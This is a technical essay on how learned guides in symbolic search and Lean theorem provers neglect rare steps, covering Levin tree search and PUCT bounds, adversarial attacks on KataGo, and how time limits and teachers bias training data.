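The proof starts from the solution's d/π, called C. Every state that the search expands before the solution has a d/π of at most C, so its depth is at most C × π. A branch of depth d adds at most d states, so the total number of states expanded is at most the sum of the depths of the branches' end states. That sum is at most C times the sum of the end states' probabilities. Those probabilities add up to at most 1, because each state divides its probability among its successors, so the total is at most C.

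For a solution of eight steps, each with a probability of 0.5, the bound is 8/0.5⁸ = 2,048 expansions, which take about 20 seconds at 10 milliseconds each. If the guide assigns one of those steps a probability of 0.001 instead, the bound rises to 1,024,000 expansions, which take about 2.8 hours.

The search may be faster than these upper limits. If every state offers two equally likely steps, only 511 states lie within eight steps of the start, so the search needs about 5 seconds. If the model underrates one step on the path and the rest of the tree is unchanged, the search expands about 66,000 states, which takes 11 minutes. Under AlphaIntegrator's ten-second limit, the first search would succeed and the second would time out, with no sign that a single badly rated step was the cause.

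Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2023), in *Levin Tree Search with Context Models*, prove that a low rating really does cost this kind of effort. If each state has a options, the number of states that rank at least as high as the solution is no less than

(d/(πm) − 1)/(a − 1)

where m is one more than the average depth at which the searched branches end. In the example, m is about 17, which gives a minimum of about 60,000. The theorem applies only if the guide's probabilities at each state add up to 1 and the search does not prune duplicate states.

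The depth in d/π also keeps the search from following an endless chain of steps that the guide rates as certain. Integration by parts, for example, turns ∫ eˣ/x dx into a finished term plus ∫ eˣ/x² dx, then leads to ∫ eˣ/x³ dx, and so on. If the guide were certain of each step, the path probability would never fall, and a search that ordered states by probability alone would never return to a less probable branch. Orseau and colleagues' 2018 paper proves that this can happen in a general tree. AlphaIntegrator's check for repeated expressions would not catch the chain, because every integral in it is new. But d/π grows with each step, which lowers the chain's priority until the search tries another branch.

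In the same paper, Levin tree search with a trained policy was tested on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. It solved all 1,000 test levels with 6.6 million expansions. About 2.7 million of these went on 998 levels, so the other two took about 3.9 million. Orseau and colleagues think the likely reason is that the policy learned only from levels it could solve in a single attempt, about 65% of them.

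They also tried the same policy with 1% of its probability spread evenly over the four possible moves, so each move had at least 0.0025. The total fell to 5.0 million expansions. Easy levels took more expansions and hard ones took fewer. The change slightly lowers the probability of each well-rated move, so long solutions made up only of such moves would have taken more expansions. The drop in the total therefore suggests that a few severely underrated moves caused many of the original policy's expansions.

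### Waiting for a first visit

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, uses a version of Monte Carlo tree search in which the guide's probabilities control how soon a move gets its turn. At each state, it selects the move a with the largest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

where Q(a) is the move's average result so far, P(a) is the guide's probability, N is the number of visits to the state, n(a) is the number of visits to the move and c is a constant. The usual name for this rule is PUCT. Unlike the infinite bonus in Vamshi and Yang's rule, the bonus for an untried move is finite here and proportional to its rating.

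One can work out how long such a move has to wait. Suppose the search has spent nearly all of its N visits on a favourite. The favourite's bonus is then close to zero, so its score is roughly its average result. The untried move has no result yet, and the program gives it a provisional value that lies D below the favourite's. The untried move gets its first visit when c · P · √N exceeds D, which means

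N > (D/cP)²

Suppose c is 1 and D is 0.2, on a scale where a loss counts as 0 and a win as 1. PUCT then first tries a move rated 0.01 after about 400 visits to the state, a move rated 0.001 after 40,000 and a move rated 0.0001 after four million. These figures leave out the favourite's bonus, which raises the first to about 580 but hardly changes the others. Lowering a step's rating tenfold makes the wait under PUCT a hundred times longer, while the Levin bound rises only tenfold.

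After the first visit, the divisor 1 + n(a) grows. If the early results leave the deficit at D, the nth visit comes at about

N = (nD/cP)²

so a move at 0.001 has had five visits after a million and gets its hundredth after 400 million. This matters whenever the point of a move shows only several moves later, since a handful of visits will not get that far.

The wait is even longer when a solution needs several neglected steps in a row. Suppose a solution begins with two steps that the guide rates at 0.01 each, both with a deficit of 0.2. The search doesn't try the second step until the state before it has had 400 visits. The first step must therefore be visited 400 times, which takes (400 × 0.2/0.01)², or 64 million, visits to the starting state. The Levin bound for a two-step solution with the same ratings would be 20,000. This comparison is unfavorable to PUCT because the example assumes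 that its value estimates are wrong, and PUCT is used to take advantage of good estimates. Without any deficit, the wait before a step is first tried is only about 1/P visits, since the search then distributes its effort roughly in proportion to the ratings.

### Whether more search repairs a bad rating

Every wait in these formulas is finite, so a bigger budget can overcome a bad rating, but only if the step is in the tree, the budget outlasts the wait, and the search identifies a good step once it has tried it. The first condition always holds in Go, so the game is a good place to test the other two.

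In March 2016 AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, lost one of its five games against the Korean champion Lee Sedol after his 78th move, an unexpected wedge in the centre of the board. According to DeepMind, the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. With the constants used above, a search would need four million visits to try such a move once. AlphaGo used a somewhat different rule, so this figure only indicates the scale.

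The wedge's low rating cannot be the whole explanation, because it no longer mattered once the move was on the board. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said during the match that AlphaGo made its mistake on move 79 but did not register it until around move 87. For several moves, the program was therefore searching from positions that included the wedge and still misjudging them.

The clearest evidence on this point comes from KataGo, a superhuman open-source Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker plays badly enough to lose to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a group of stones that closes into a ring and then capturing the whole group. It won 95.7% of its games when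 KataGo made 4,096 visits per move, enough to play much better than the best humans. It still won 72% at ten million visits, against a version of KataGo with a different rule about passing.

With c = 1 and D = 0.2, ten million visits should be enough for the search to try any move with a rating above about 0.00006. If KataGo still loses, a more plausible explanation is that it tries good moves but misjudges the positions they lead to. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suspect that KataGo's learned method for judging whether a group is in danger fails for rings. If so, the deficit D stays large however many times the search visits the move.

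KataGo's training may help such errors persist. As Wang and colleagues explain, the program learns from games against itself. Its guide learns to imitate the results of its own search, and its value estimate learns to predict who wins. In a search of 1,000 visits, a move with a rating of 0.001 and a deficit of 0.2 gets no visits, so imitation teaches the guide to rate it even lower. The value estimate has a similar problem if neither side can attack a ring effectively, because few games will show that rings are vulnerable. Self-play programs commonly add random noise to the ratings to encourage exploration, but this does not guarantee that they find every weakness.

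Adding rings to the training data should help if their rarity is the problem. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of self-play games from hand-made positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The new versions defended well against the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then adapted the attackers to the new versions. One won 65% of its games against the network of December 2023 at 4,096 visits, and another won 56% against the network of May 2024 at 65,536 visits.

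Tseng and colleagues also tried training the defender much more heavily against attacks. They trained attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds, and the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker. The final defender beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. But the ninth-round attacker, trained to beat this defender, won 42% of its games even when the defender used 65,536 visits. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% when the defender used 512 visits. Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer did not remove the weakness either.

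These attacks still used rings, with differences in size, position and the stones inside that hardly matter to a human player. The defender had learned to handle the many examples it saw but not close variants of them, so neglect of rare cases can explain only part of the failure.

More search did help against another attack, which gets KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. This attack won 91% of its games at 512 visits but far fewer at high visit counts. Apparently a longer search could avoid that mistake, but it often repeated the misjudgement of rings.

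The attackers' win rates overstate how often such failures occur in normal play, because the attackers steer every game towards them. No opponent selects the problems in a collection of integrals, so the failure rate there depends on how often the neglected cases come up.

### Sampling from a narrow model

Many Lean provers don't build a search tree. A language model writes a complete proof, Lean checks it, and if it fails, the model writes another one at random. If the model produces a correct proof with probability p, the chance that k independent samples all fail is

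(1 − p)^k

If each sample succeeds with probability p = 0.001, 64 samples have a 6% chance of at least one success and 128 have a 12% chance. Unlike Levin tree search, sampling keeps no record of its failures and may repeat them. In the Sokoban experiments, 200 samples of up to 200 moves per level solved 881 of the 1,000 levels with 5.8 million expansions. Levin tree search solved all 1,000 with 6.6 million.

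*Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (Burton, 2026) examined how varied such samples are. It mainly studied DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, a model that learned to write proofs partly by reinforcement learning, in which successful proofs earn a reward. The model solved 38 of the 244 test problems in miniF2F with 16 samples per problem, 42 with 32, and no more with 64.

Burton then began each proof attempt with one of 15 fixed openings, cycling through them. Fourteen were standard tactics such as "simplify" or "introduce the variables", and one was empty. From the sixteenth attempt on, Burton also included short hints in plain language.

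| Samples per problem | Solved by ordinary sampling | Solved with fixed openings |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 38 | 55 |
| 32 | 42 | 58 |
| 64 | 42 | 60 |

The extra attempts helped so little because they rarely tried a new first tactic. For 120 of the 244 theorems, every recorded sample began with the same tactic, and the median theorem got only two different openings in 64 samples. If the model gives a useful opening a probability of 0.001, that opening will usually not appear in 64 samples.

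Sixteen paraphrases of the instruction also solved 38 problems, and adding meaningless comments reduced the total to 25, so the improvement did not come from varied wording. Burton checked 24 newly solved theorems and found only three that the prescribed tactic had proved essentially by itself.

Of the 17 additional theorems proved with 16 samples, 15 were easy enough that other provers solved them in at least three of four comparison runs, and none were among the 117 that no comparison run had solved. This fits neglect rather well, because the model could finish these proofs but seldom started them the right way.

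The size of the effect is less certain. The plateau between 32 and 64 samples comes from a single series of runs. At 16 samples, Burton repeated the comparison with three random seeds and found a gain each time, averaging 12.3 theorems. The starting point was also very low, whereas the same model solved about half of miniF2F in DeepSeek's own evaluation. Part of the gain may therefore come from prompts that suited the model better.

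Other models gained little or did worse. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 127 theorems instead of 126, including three that no ordinary sampling run of any tested model had solved. Goedel-Prover, which learned from example proofs without reinforcement learning, solved ten fewer on average. Burton suggests that reinforcement learning narrows the choice of openings in a way that imitation doesn't. But the model with the weakest baseline gained most, and the other two had less room to improve, so the data don't show whether the training method or the room for improvement explains the difference. A fixed list of openings also uses up attempts on bad ones when a model already chooses its openings well.

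### Unfamiliar types of problem

The search can also neglect whole types of problem if the steps they need are rare in the training data. Combinatorics is the best-known candidate. In July 2024 Google DeepMind tried two systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof, which searches for Lean proofs, solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, even though AlphaProof kept training on variants of the contest problems during the attempt.

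AlphaProof solved the contest's hardest problem, which only five human contestants solved, so general difficulty doesn't explain its failure on the two combinatorics problems. Combinatorics problems often describe a game, a grid or a process, which can be awkward to express in Lean. They may also need a construction unlike anything in the training data. Two problems are too few to tell whether the failures came from poor formal statements or from steps the model rated as unlikely.

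A year later the gap was smaller. Experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which wrote their proofs in ordinary language, each solved five of the six problems of the 2025 olympiad, as did Aristotle, a system by the company Harmonic that produces Lean proofs. All three solved the first problem, a combinatorial question about lines and points, and missed the last, which asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles in a certain arrangement on a large grid. Few human contestants solved the last problem either. By then, combinatorics as a whole was no longer out of reach, and the systems could just as well have missed the last problem because it was hard.

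Olympiads provide only a few new problems each year, whereas a program can generate any number of theorems of an unusual type. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this with two types in *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science*. In the first, the task is to prove that a given Turing machine (an idealised computer) with one to four working states halts, or that it runs for ever. The Busy Beaver is the machine of a given size that runs longest before halting. Its running time is known for these sizes, so a program can classify any other machine of the same size by simulating it for one step longer, because a machine still running at that point will never halt.

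DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, the best of the specialised provers, solved 115 of 200 such problems. Its 7-billion-parameter version solved 38, and three other specialised provers of similar size solved none. QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, solved 98. Training on formal proofs evidently did not guarantee competence on this type of problem. Goedel-Prover sometimes did not address the question. In one case, it instead stated and tried to prove a theorem about a recursively defined sequence of numbers, a familiar kind of textbook exercise.

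The zeros call for some caution. Zhang and colleagues allowed 16 attempts per problem, but they also report that the open models always chose the most probable next token. If so, the 16 attempts would be practically identical, and a model's score would show only what it could do in one attempt.

The second type consists of equations between 32-bit numbers that mix ordinary arithmetic with operations on single bits. A simple example is

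x + y = (x ⊕ y) + 2(x ∧ y)

where ⊕ marks the positions in which the bits differ and ∧ those in which both are 1. The first term adds without carrying, and the second puts in the carries. For the linear equations in the test, a fixed procedure rewrites both sides as sums of the same four terms and compares the coefficients. Even so, the best prover, again DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, solved only 12 of 100 with a library of suitable lemmas at hand. Without the library it solved none, and no model solved any of the 40 non-linear equations.

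Zhang and colleagues also split ten proofs into 356 single steps and asked two models to pick the right lemma for each. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B picked correctly for 258 steps, or 72%. If its errors were independent, it would complete a proof of about 36 steps roughly once in 100,000 attempts. It therefore probably reached its 12 successes another way. In the published examples, it passes the goal to bv_decide, an automatic solver for bit-vector problems.

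OpenAI's o4-mini, a general reasoning model, picked the right lemma 352 times, or 98.9% of the time. By the same calculation, it should complete about two thirds of the proofs, but it completed 2 of 100 with the library. In the step test, the model received the correct state each time and only had to pick a lemma. To complete a proof, it also had to write valid Lean code throughout and track how each rewrite changed the expression. In a guided search, the engine would do that bookkeeping. The low score on complete proofs is therefore not evidence that the model rates the right lemmas as unlikely.

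## How time limits and teachers shape the training data

A guide neglects steps that were rare in its training data, but those steps may not be rare in the problems people want to solve. A worked solution enters the data only if some source supplies the problem and a teacher solves it, usually within a time limit. A system that trains on its own solutions repeats this selection in every round. The source, the teacher and the time limit can each make a kind of problem rarer in the data or remove it altogether. Removing it turns rare-case neglect into a support gap, because the guide then has no examples of that kind to learn from.

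### The source of the problems

AlphaIntegrator's integrals come from a random generator that Ünsal and colleagues adapted from Lample and Charton. The generator first draws the shape of an expression tree with 3 to 50 nodes, with each size equally likely. Each leaf becomes x with probability 3/4, and otherwise π, e or a whole number from 0 to 10. Nodes with one branch get a function such as sine, hyperbolic cosine or logarithm. Nodes with two branches get addition or multiplication with probability 1/3 each, and subtraction or division with probability 1/6 each. Ünsal and colleagues made subtraction and division less likely because they often cancel terms and produce duplicates.

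A factor of two compounds with each operator. If two expressions have the same shape and five operators, the one with five multiplications is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely as the one with five divisions.

Removing duplicates changes the mix again by making short expressions rarer. The generator draws three-node expressions about 2% of the time, but only a few thousand different ones exist, so they make up a tiny fraction of the roughly five million distinct expressions it produced. This shortage probably does little damage, even though most textbook integrals are short, because the guide trains on single steps and long solutions pass through many short integrals.

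Rarity alone doesn't make a case hard. The generator's four binary operators don't include powers, so x⁴² can arise only through simplification. Yet AlphaIntegrator failed on just 0.4% of integrals of the form kx⁴². The power rule is the same for every exponent, and the guide only has to recognise a pattern that is common in its training data with smaller exponents.

Collections of real problems can be just as uneven. Most research on variable orders for cylindrical algebraic decomposition uses SMT-LIB, a public library of problems for testing automatic solvers. Many of its problems come from MetiTarski, a theorem prover that calls such a solver repeatedly while it looks for a proof. Two groups independently noticed that, for problems with three variables, one of the six possible orders was the fastest far more often than the others. *Data Augmentation for Mathematical Objects* (del Río and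 England, 2023) reports that the most frequent order was fastest for 406 of 1,019 problems and the least frequent for 51, while an even split would give each order about 170. *Revisiting Variable Ordering for Real Quantifier Elimination using Machine Learning* (Hester, Hitaj and colleagues, 2023) reports that, of 6,895 records, one order was fastest in 2,657 and another in 580.

Variable names are arbitrary, so there is no mathematical reason for this. A likely cause is that programs generated most of the problems and named the variables systematically. A model can gain accuracy from this bias without learning anything about polynomials. In del Río and England's test set, always choosing the most common order would be right for 80 of 204 problems, or 39%.

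Both groups removed the bias by renaming variables. If x₂, x₁, x₃ is the best order for the polynomials x₁² − x₂ and x₃³ − 1, then swapping the names of x₁ and x₂ gives a new problem whose best order is x₁, x₂, x₃. The label of the new problem is known without computing another decomposition. Del Río and England trained five kinds of model on the original problems, on an equally large set with randomly permuted names, and on a set with all six versions of each problem. The average accuracies were:

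| Training data | Tested on the original mix | Tested on balanced problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 815 problems | 52% | 28% |
| Balanced, 815 problems | 41% | 41% |
| All six versions, 4,890 problems | 53% | 54% |

Random guessing would score 17%. The models trained on the original data had therefore learned something about polynomials, but much of their apparent skill was knowledge of the bias. (Del Río and England give average improvements of 27% and 63% in their text, which are smaller than the ones their tables imply.)

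Hester and colleagues found a similar drop in accuracy, from 53–59% on the original mix to 29–34% on the balanced one. Training on all renamings brought accuracy back to 50–57%. This recovery is less certain because they split the data into training and test sets after the renaming, not before it as Del Río and England did, so a test problem could be a renamed copy of a training problem.

Because waiting time matters more to users than accuracy, Del Río and England (2024), in *Lessons on Datasets and Paradigms in Machine Learning for Symbolic Computation*, also measured how long the decompositions took with the orders that the models chose. On balanced test problems, balancing the training data cut the total time by 28% on average, and adding all six versions cut it by 38%. With one type of model, a random forest, the number of decompositions that finished within the time limit rose from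 5,375 to 5,884, so the biased training data had left some problems unsolved as well as slowing others.

The same library also contains many problems that differ only in one coefficient. When del Río and England discarded problems with the same number of cells in all six orders, only 1,019 of 5,599 problems remained. Hester and colleagues kept such near-duplicates and reached about the same accuracy with more than six times as many original problems. Repeating a problem type adds little information about it but reduces every other type's share of the data.

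Random polynomials avoid this kind of repetition, but may not resemble the problems that arise in practice. Shafiq and colleagues describe an agent that learned to choose variable orders on random polynomials. It clearly outperformed other methods on them, but its lead was smaller on SMT-LIB.

### SymPy's omissions

Once the generator has produced an integral, SymPy has to integrate it step by step. Ünsal and colleagues list three simple examples that it misses:

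- For ∫ 1/cos x dx, SymPy's search through simple trigonometric integrals does not cover the case.
- For ∫ x cosh x dx, it never tries integration by parts, which would give x sinh x − cosh x.
- For ∫ cos 2x tan x dx, it rewrites cos 2x as cos² x − sin² x, but does not replace tan x with sin x/cos x, which would turn the first part into the easy integral ∫ sin x cos x dx.

AlphaIntegrator's own engine has rules for all the steps mentioned here, but the guide has no SymPy solutions to these integrals from which to learn when to use those rules.

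A term that SymPy can't integrate can keep many longer expressions out of the training data, because SymPy has to solve every part of an integral to solve the whole. If it could integrate 95% of terms and the failures were independent, it would solve 95% of integrals with one term but only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of sums with ten. Long sums would then make up a smaller share of the data than of the generator's output, even though their individual terms were no harder.

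Some losses at this stage are harmless. Many random expressions have no antiderivative that the engine could write down, and dropping them keeps the guide from learning to pursue them. But a missing solution doesn't show whether the integral has no closed form or has one that SymPy can't find.

Such gaps can also affect a system that learns without worked solutions. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving*, O'Keeffe (2026) trained an agent that earns rewards for simplifying equations and has to discover the steps itself. O'Keeffe built the agent's two main collections of equations by applying random operations to x and discarding every equation that SymPy could not solve. SymPy also checks the agent's answers by substitution. If SymPy's simplification raises an error or exceeds a size limit, the attempt counts as unsolved, even if the answer was right.

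### Cases that run out of time

A teacher with no gaps would still need time. Suppose a collection contains 900 common problems, which take one second on average, and 100 rare ones, which take 30 seconds on average, with exponentially distributed times in both groups. The chance that a problem with mean time m finishes within a limit L is

1 − e^(−L/m)

With a limit of 10 seconds, almost all the common problems finish. Each rare problem finishes with probability 1 − e^(−1/3) ≈ 0.28, so about 28 of the 100 rare problems remain in the data, and their share falls from 10% to 3%.

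| Time limit | Common problems kept | Rare problems kept | Rare share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 569 | 3 | 0.6% |
| 10 s | 900 | 28 | 3.1% |
| 30 s | 900 | 63 | 6.6% |
| 120 s | 900 | 98 | 9.8% |

The 28 remaining examples are also unrepresentative. They took 4.7 seconds on average, so the guide is trained on the easiest examples of the rare type and hardly any typical ones.

If the guide can't tell the two groups apart, it rates the step that the rare problems need at 0.03 instead of 0.10. By the formulas in the previous section, that lower rating raises the Levin bound by a factor of 3.3 and the wait for a first visit under PUCT by a factor of about 11.

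Short time limits are tempting because rare problems yield few solutions for the computing time they take. With the 10-second limit, the teacher solves 900 common problems in about 900 seconds, but only 28 rare ones in about 850 seconds. Raising the limit to 120 seconds would add 70 rare problems at about 30 seconds each. The same computing time would add more than 2,000 common problems, and the data set would look much larger.

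The loss is easy to overlook if the test problems are filtered by the same time limit. A guide that solved every common problem and no rare one would score 97% on the filtered collection but 90% on the original one.

Del Río and England used such a filter in their 2024 study. They timed all six variable orders for each of 5,942 problems, with a limit of 30 seconds, or 60 if no order had finished by then. They discarded the 343 problems for which no order finished within 60 seconds. These were only 6% of the collection, but they may include problems for which a good guide would be most useful, because one order might take two minutes and another several days.

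For the remaining problems, some orders finished and others timed out. The timeouts cause no difficulty when the task is to name the fastest order, because the label depends only on the runs that finished. But del Río and England also wanted to add up the time each model's choices would take, which required a number for every run. They counted a timed-out run as twice the limit. With a 30-second limit, an order that takes 29 seconds counts as 29, while one that would take 31 seconds or a week counts as 60.

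They chose this rule to penalise bad choices, and it does so. It also makes the totals depend partly on an invented number. The same difficulty arises for a model that learns to predict computation times, since it can't learn the difference between a minute and a week from data in which both have the same value. (Statistical methods for censored runs can use the fact that a run exceeded the limit without assigning it an exact time.)

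### A prover as its own teacher

Many provers have no external teacher after their initial training. In *expert iteration*, the current model attempts problems, the symbolic engine checks the results, and the successful solutions become training data for the next model. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) assumes this kind of training, starting from a set of theorems whose proofs are all known, such as elementary-school problems, and expanding the set each round.

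The new data depend on what the model can already do. Suppose there are 500 problems of each of two types, and the model gets eight attempts at each problem. It succeeds with probability 0.5 per attempt on the first type and 0.01 on the second, so it solves about 498 problems of the first type and 39 of the second. The second type makes up half of all the problems but only 7% of the newly solved ones. If the system keeps every correct proof instead of one per problem, it collects about 2,000 proofs of the first type and 40 of the second, and the second type's share drops to 2%.

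Those 39 proofs may still help a great deal. If training on them raises the success rate from 0.01 to 0.05, the model will solve about 168 problems of the second type in the next round. But if the rate had started at 0.0001, there would have been about a two-thirds chance that none of the 4,000 attempts produced a proof, leaving the model with nothing to learn from.

This kind of filter shaped the Sokoban policy in the previous section, which learned only from levels it could solve in a single attempt. In *Compile to Compress* (2026), a Lean prover can keep revising its last failed proof until it finds a correct one or exhausts its budget. Successful sequences become training data, including the repairs, so failed attempts are useful if they eventually lead to a proof. Theorems the prover never solves contribute nothing. The system also balances repairs with problems solved at the first attempt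 so that neither dominates the training data.

Reported gains often shrink from one round of training to the next. *OptProver* (2026), which trains a Lean prover for optimisation theory, saw its largest improvement in the first round and attributes the later slowdown to hard problems and long proofs. *Partial Label Learning for Automated Theorem Proving* (2025) describes a prover that learned from the shortest proof it had found for each problem. On the M2K collection, the prover solved 548 problems before this training and then 935, 1,072, 1,114, 1,153 and 1,175 over five rounds. On MPTP2078, it went from 280 to 404, 478, 473, 509 and 547, and still gained 38 problems in the last round.

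A slowdown like the one on M2K could occur because a prover improves mostly where it is already strong, or because the remaining problems are harder. Total counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

O'Keeffe's agent offsets the bias towards equations it can already solve by practising mastered ones less often. The chance that it practises an equation is inversely proportional to the number of times it has already solved it. The agent also stores its successful solutions and replays them during training. Although replay favours what already works, it raised the share of solved test equations from 10% to 50% on the larger of two collections. It did not make training reliable at ten times the scale, where some runs learned the task and others collapsed, depending on the random seed.

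### How AlphaIntegrator outscored SymPy

AlphaIntegrator's main result suggests that a guide can solve problems its teacher does not. On 10,000 test expressions that were not in the training data, AlphaIntegrator solved 87.3% with a limit of 10 seconds per problem, while its teacher, SymPy, solved 83.3% with a limit of 120 seconds. It also examined about half as many states per solved problem as SymPy.

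AlphaIntegrator must therefore have solved at least 400 of the test problems that SymPy missed, and possibly up to 1,670. But SymPy was not its only source of solutions. Ünsal and colleagues had extended the data using the formula for integration by parts,

∫ Φ(x)ψ(x) dx = Φ(x)Ψ(x) − ∫ φ(x)Ψ(x) dx

where φ and ψ are the derivatives of Φ and Ψ. They generated random functions Φ and Ψ and looked for cases in which the data already contained a solution of the integral on the right. Adding one step at the beginning then gave a complete solution of the integral on the left.

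Integration by parts can fill gaps that SymPy leaves in the training data. With Φ = x and Ψ = sinh x, the left side of the formula is ∫ x cosh x dx, which SymPy misses, but the right side needs only ∫ sinh x dx. The formula therefore supplies a training example that SymPy alone would not.

The extension by parts probably supplied some of the test set as well. Every test expression came with a worked solution. If SymPy had produced all of these solutions, it would probably have solved nearly all the test problems again, unless it had more than 120 seconds per problem the first time. The 16.7% that it missed therefore most likely came from the extension by parts. If so, AlphaIntegrator had trained on many problems built in the same way, and its lead over SymPy is weaker evidence of generalisation than the two scores suggest.

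The three omissions above are better evidence that the guide can go beyond SymPy. Ünsal and colleagues found such cases by examining integrals that AlphaIntegrator solved and SymPy did not. The extension by parts is an obvious way to reach x cosh x, but not 1/cos x. For 1/cos x, the guide may have combined steps it had seen in the solutions of other integrals. A missing problem type matters much less if all its steps occur elsewhere in the data.

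It is unclear how much each source contributed, because Ünsal and colleagues do not report results for a guide trained without the extension. The extension may even make the guide worse on some integrals. All the solutions it adds begin with integration by parts, which makes that step more common in the data, but integration by parts is the wrong first step for integrals such as ∫ x e^(x²) dx.

### When a shorter limit helps

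A time limit can also improve training. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) trained STP-Lean, a seven-billion-parameter model, to write whole Lean proofs. For each of 10,000 theorems, the model wrote four proofs at a time, and Lean checked them. A correct proof earned a reward of 1, but a proof that Lean could not check in time counted as a failure even if it was correct.

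Of the four time limits tested (5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds), 5 seconds gave the worst results, because even fairly simple proofs often took longer to check. The other three were much better. The 15-second limit was the best overall, and both 10 and 15 seconds sometimes beat 30. With the 15-second limit, the trained model solved 59.2% of miniF2F with 64 attempts per problem, up from 56.7% before this training. On ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate mathematics, the score barely changed, going from 19.1% to 19.0%.

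The method fails at 5 seconds because it compares the four proofs of a theorem with each other. If none of them earns the reward, the outcomes do not show which proofs were better. Suppose half of all proofs are correct, and a fifth of the correct ones finish within the limit. Then each proof earns the reward with probability 0.1, and all four miss it for 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of theorems. If nine tenths of the correct proofs finish in time, all four miss it for only 9% of theorems.

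The advantage over 30 seconds is more surprising. Kim and Yun suggest that the shorter limits discard overly complex proofs and so train the model to write concise, standard ones. Their model writes Lean code without explanation in ordinary language, and longer code is slower to check and more likely to contain an error. They propose that the model then writes concise proofs for new theorems too.

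This is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. The comparison of time limits covered only one model. Scores at 15 seconds varied by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points between repeated evaluations, and the gain from training was at most 2.5 points, so a small difference between 15 and 30 seconds could be noise.

Other work supports part of the explanation. *Partial Label Learning for Automated Theorem Proving* compared training on the shortest, the longest and a random proof of each problem, and the shortest tended to work best. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) trains a model to shorten proofs without relying on a time limit to select them. It starts with 145,000 Lean proofs, generates four shorter candidates for each, and keeps the shortest version that Lean accepts. The model then trains on examples where the new proof is at most 80% as long as the old one. If no candidate works, the old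 proof stays in the collection for the next round, so no theorem disappears.

Both methods choose between proofs of the same theorem, whereas a time limit can also remove a theorem from the data entirely. Suppose one theorem has a proof that takes 4 seconds to check and another that takes 25, while a second theorem has only a 25-second proof. A 15-second limit removes the first theorem's clumsy proof, which keeps a bad habit out of the data, but it also removes the second theorem's only proof, which loses a useful example. To tell which effect dominates, one can raise the limit and count how many of the added proofs are for new theorems rather than ones already in the data.

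An average score can hide the loss. Suppose 90% of the test problems are common and 10% are rare. If a shorter time limit raises the success rate on the common ones from 90% to 93% but lowers it on the rare ones from 50% to 30%, the overall success rate still rises from 86% to 86.7%.

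## How these failures compare with other failures outside the training distribution

A guide that does badly on a rare type of problem can score well for as long as that type stays rare. Suppose its error rate is 2% on common problems and 40% on rare ones. If r is the share of rare problems, the overall error rate is

(1 − r) × 2% + r × 40%

This comes to 2.4% if 1% of the problems are rare and to 21% if half of them are. The guide's performance on each type of problem is the same in both cases, and only the mix of problems differs.

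The guide therefore already does badly on rare cases before any shift, and the shift makes this visible in the total error rate. In the first mix, a test set of 1,000 problems contains ten rare ones, of which the guide misses about four. It also misses about 20 of the common ones, so anyone trying to improve the score would work on those. Halving the error rate on common problems would lower the total error rate from 2.4% to 1.4% in the first mix, but only from 21% to 20.5% in the second.

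### Four kinds of shift

*Distribution shift* is the general name for a difference between the problems in a system's training data and the problems it meets in use. A changed mix is one kind. At least three others matter for symbolic search, and each has a simple example in integration:

| Kind of shift | In training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Changed proportions of known types | 999 integrals like ∫ x eˣ dx for every one like ∫ x e^(x²) dx | Equal numbers of both |
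| Changed inputs, same method | ∫ 3 cos 5x dx | ∫ 412 cos 1630x dx |
| Support gap | No integral whose answer needs the function Si | ∫ sin(4x)/x dx |
| Longer or newly combined problems | ∫ x²⁰⁹ dx and ∫ x⁷⁶⁴ dx | ∫ (x²⁰⁹ + x⁷⁶⁴) dx |

(Si, the sine integral, is by definition an antiderivative of sin(x)/x. Mathematicians gave it a name because no combination of elementary functions will do.)

When only the proportions of problem types change, the guide has already seen every type, and its old error rate on each type can be used to predict the new overall rate. If the formula above predicts a failure rate of 21% and the system fails on 30% of problems, something besides the mix has changed.

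Changed inputs are a case of *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change but the right answer to any given input does not. Strictly speaking, all four rows of the table are covariate shifts, because the integral of a given function never changes. The right answer for a spam filter can change, since the same message may be welcome one year and unwanted the next. The right answers for a guide are not quite as stable as the mathematics, because a guide predicts steps, and the right step depends on the engine. If a new version of a proof library renames a lemma, a command that used to finish a goal now causes an error.

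Whether an unfamiliar input is a changed input or a support gap depends on what the guide has learned to treat as the same. The coefficient 1630 may never occur in the training data, while cosines with other coefficients occur thousands of times. Those cosines are relevant examples only if the guide ignores the coefficient when it chooses a rule.

Machine learning researchers call a change in the proportions of known groups *subpopulation shift*. They also study two reasons why a model with a good test score may fail on other data, and both occur in symbolic computation.

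One failure outside the training distribution is *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on a cue that occurs with the right answer in the training data but isn't the reason for it. The variable names that misled models choosing variable orders, described in the previous section, were such a cue. Rarity can't fully explain those errors, because even the least common order was the fastest for 5% of del Río and England's problems. The models could lower their training loss more easily by using the names than by using the polynomials.

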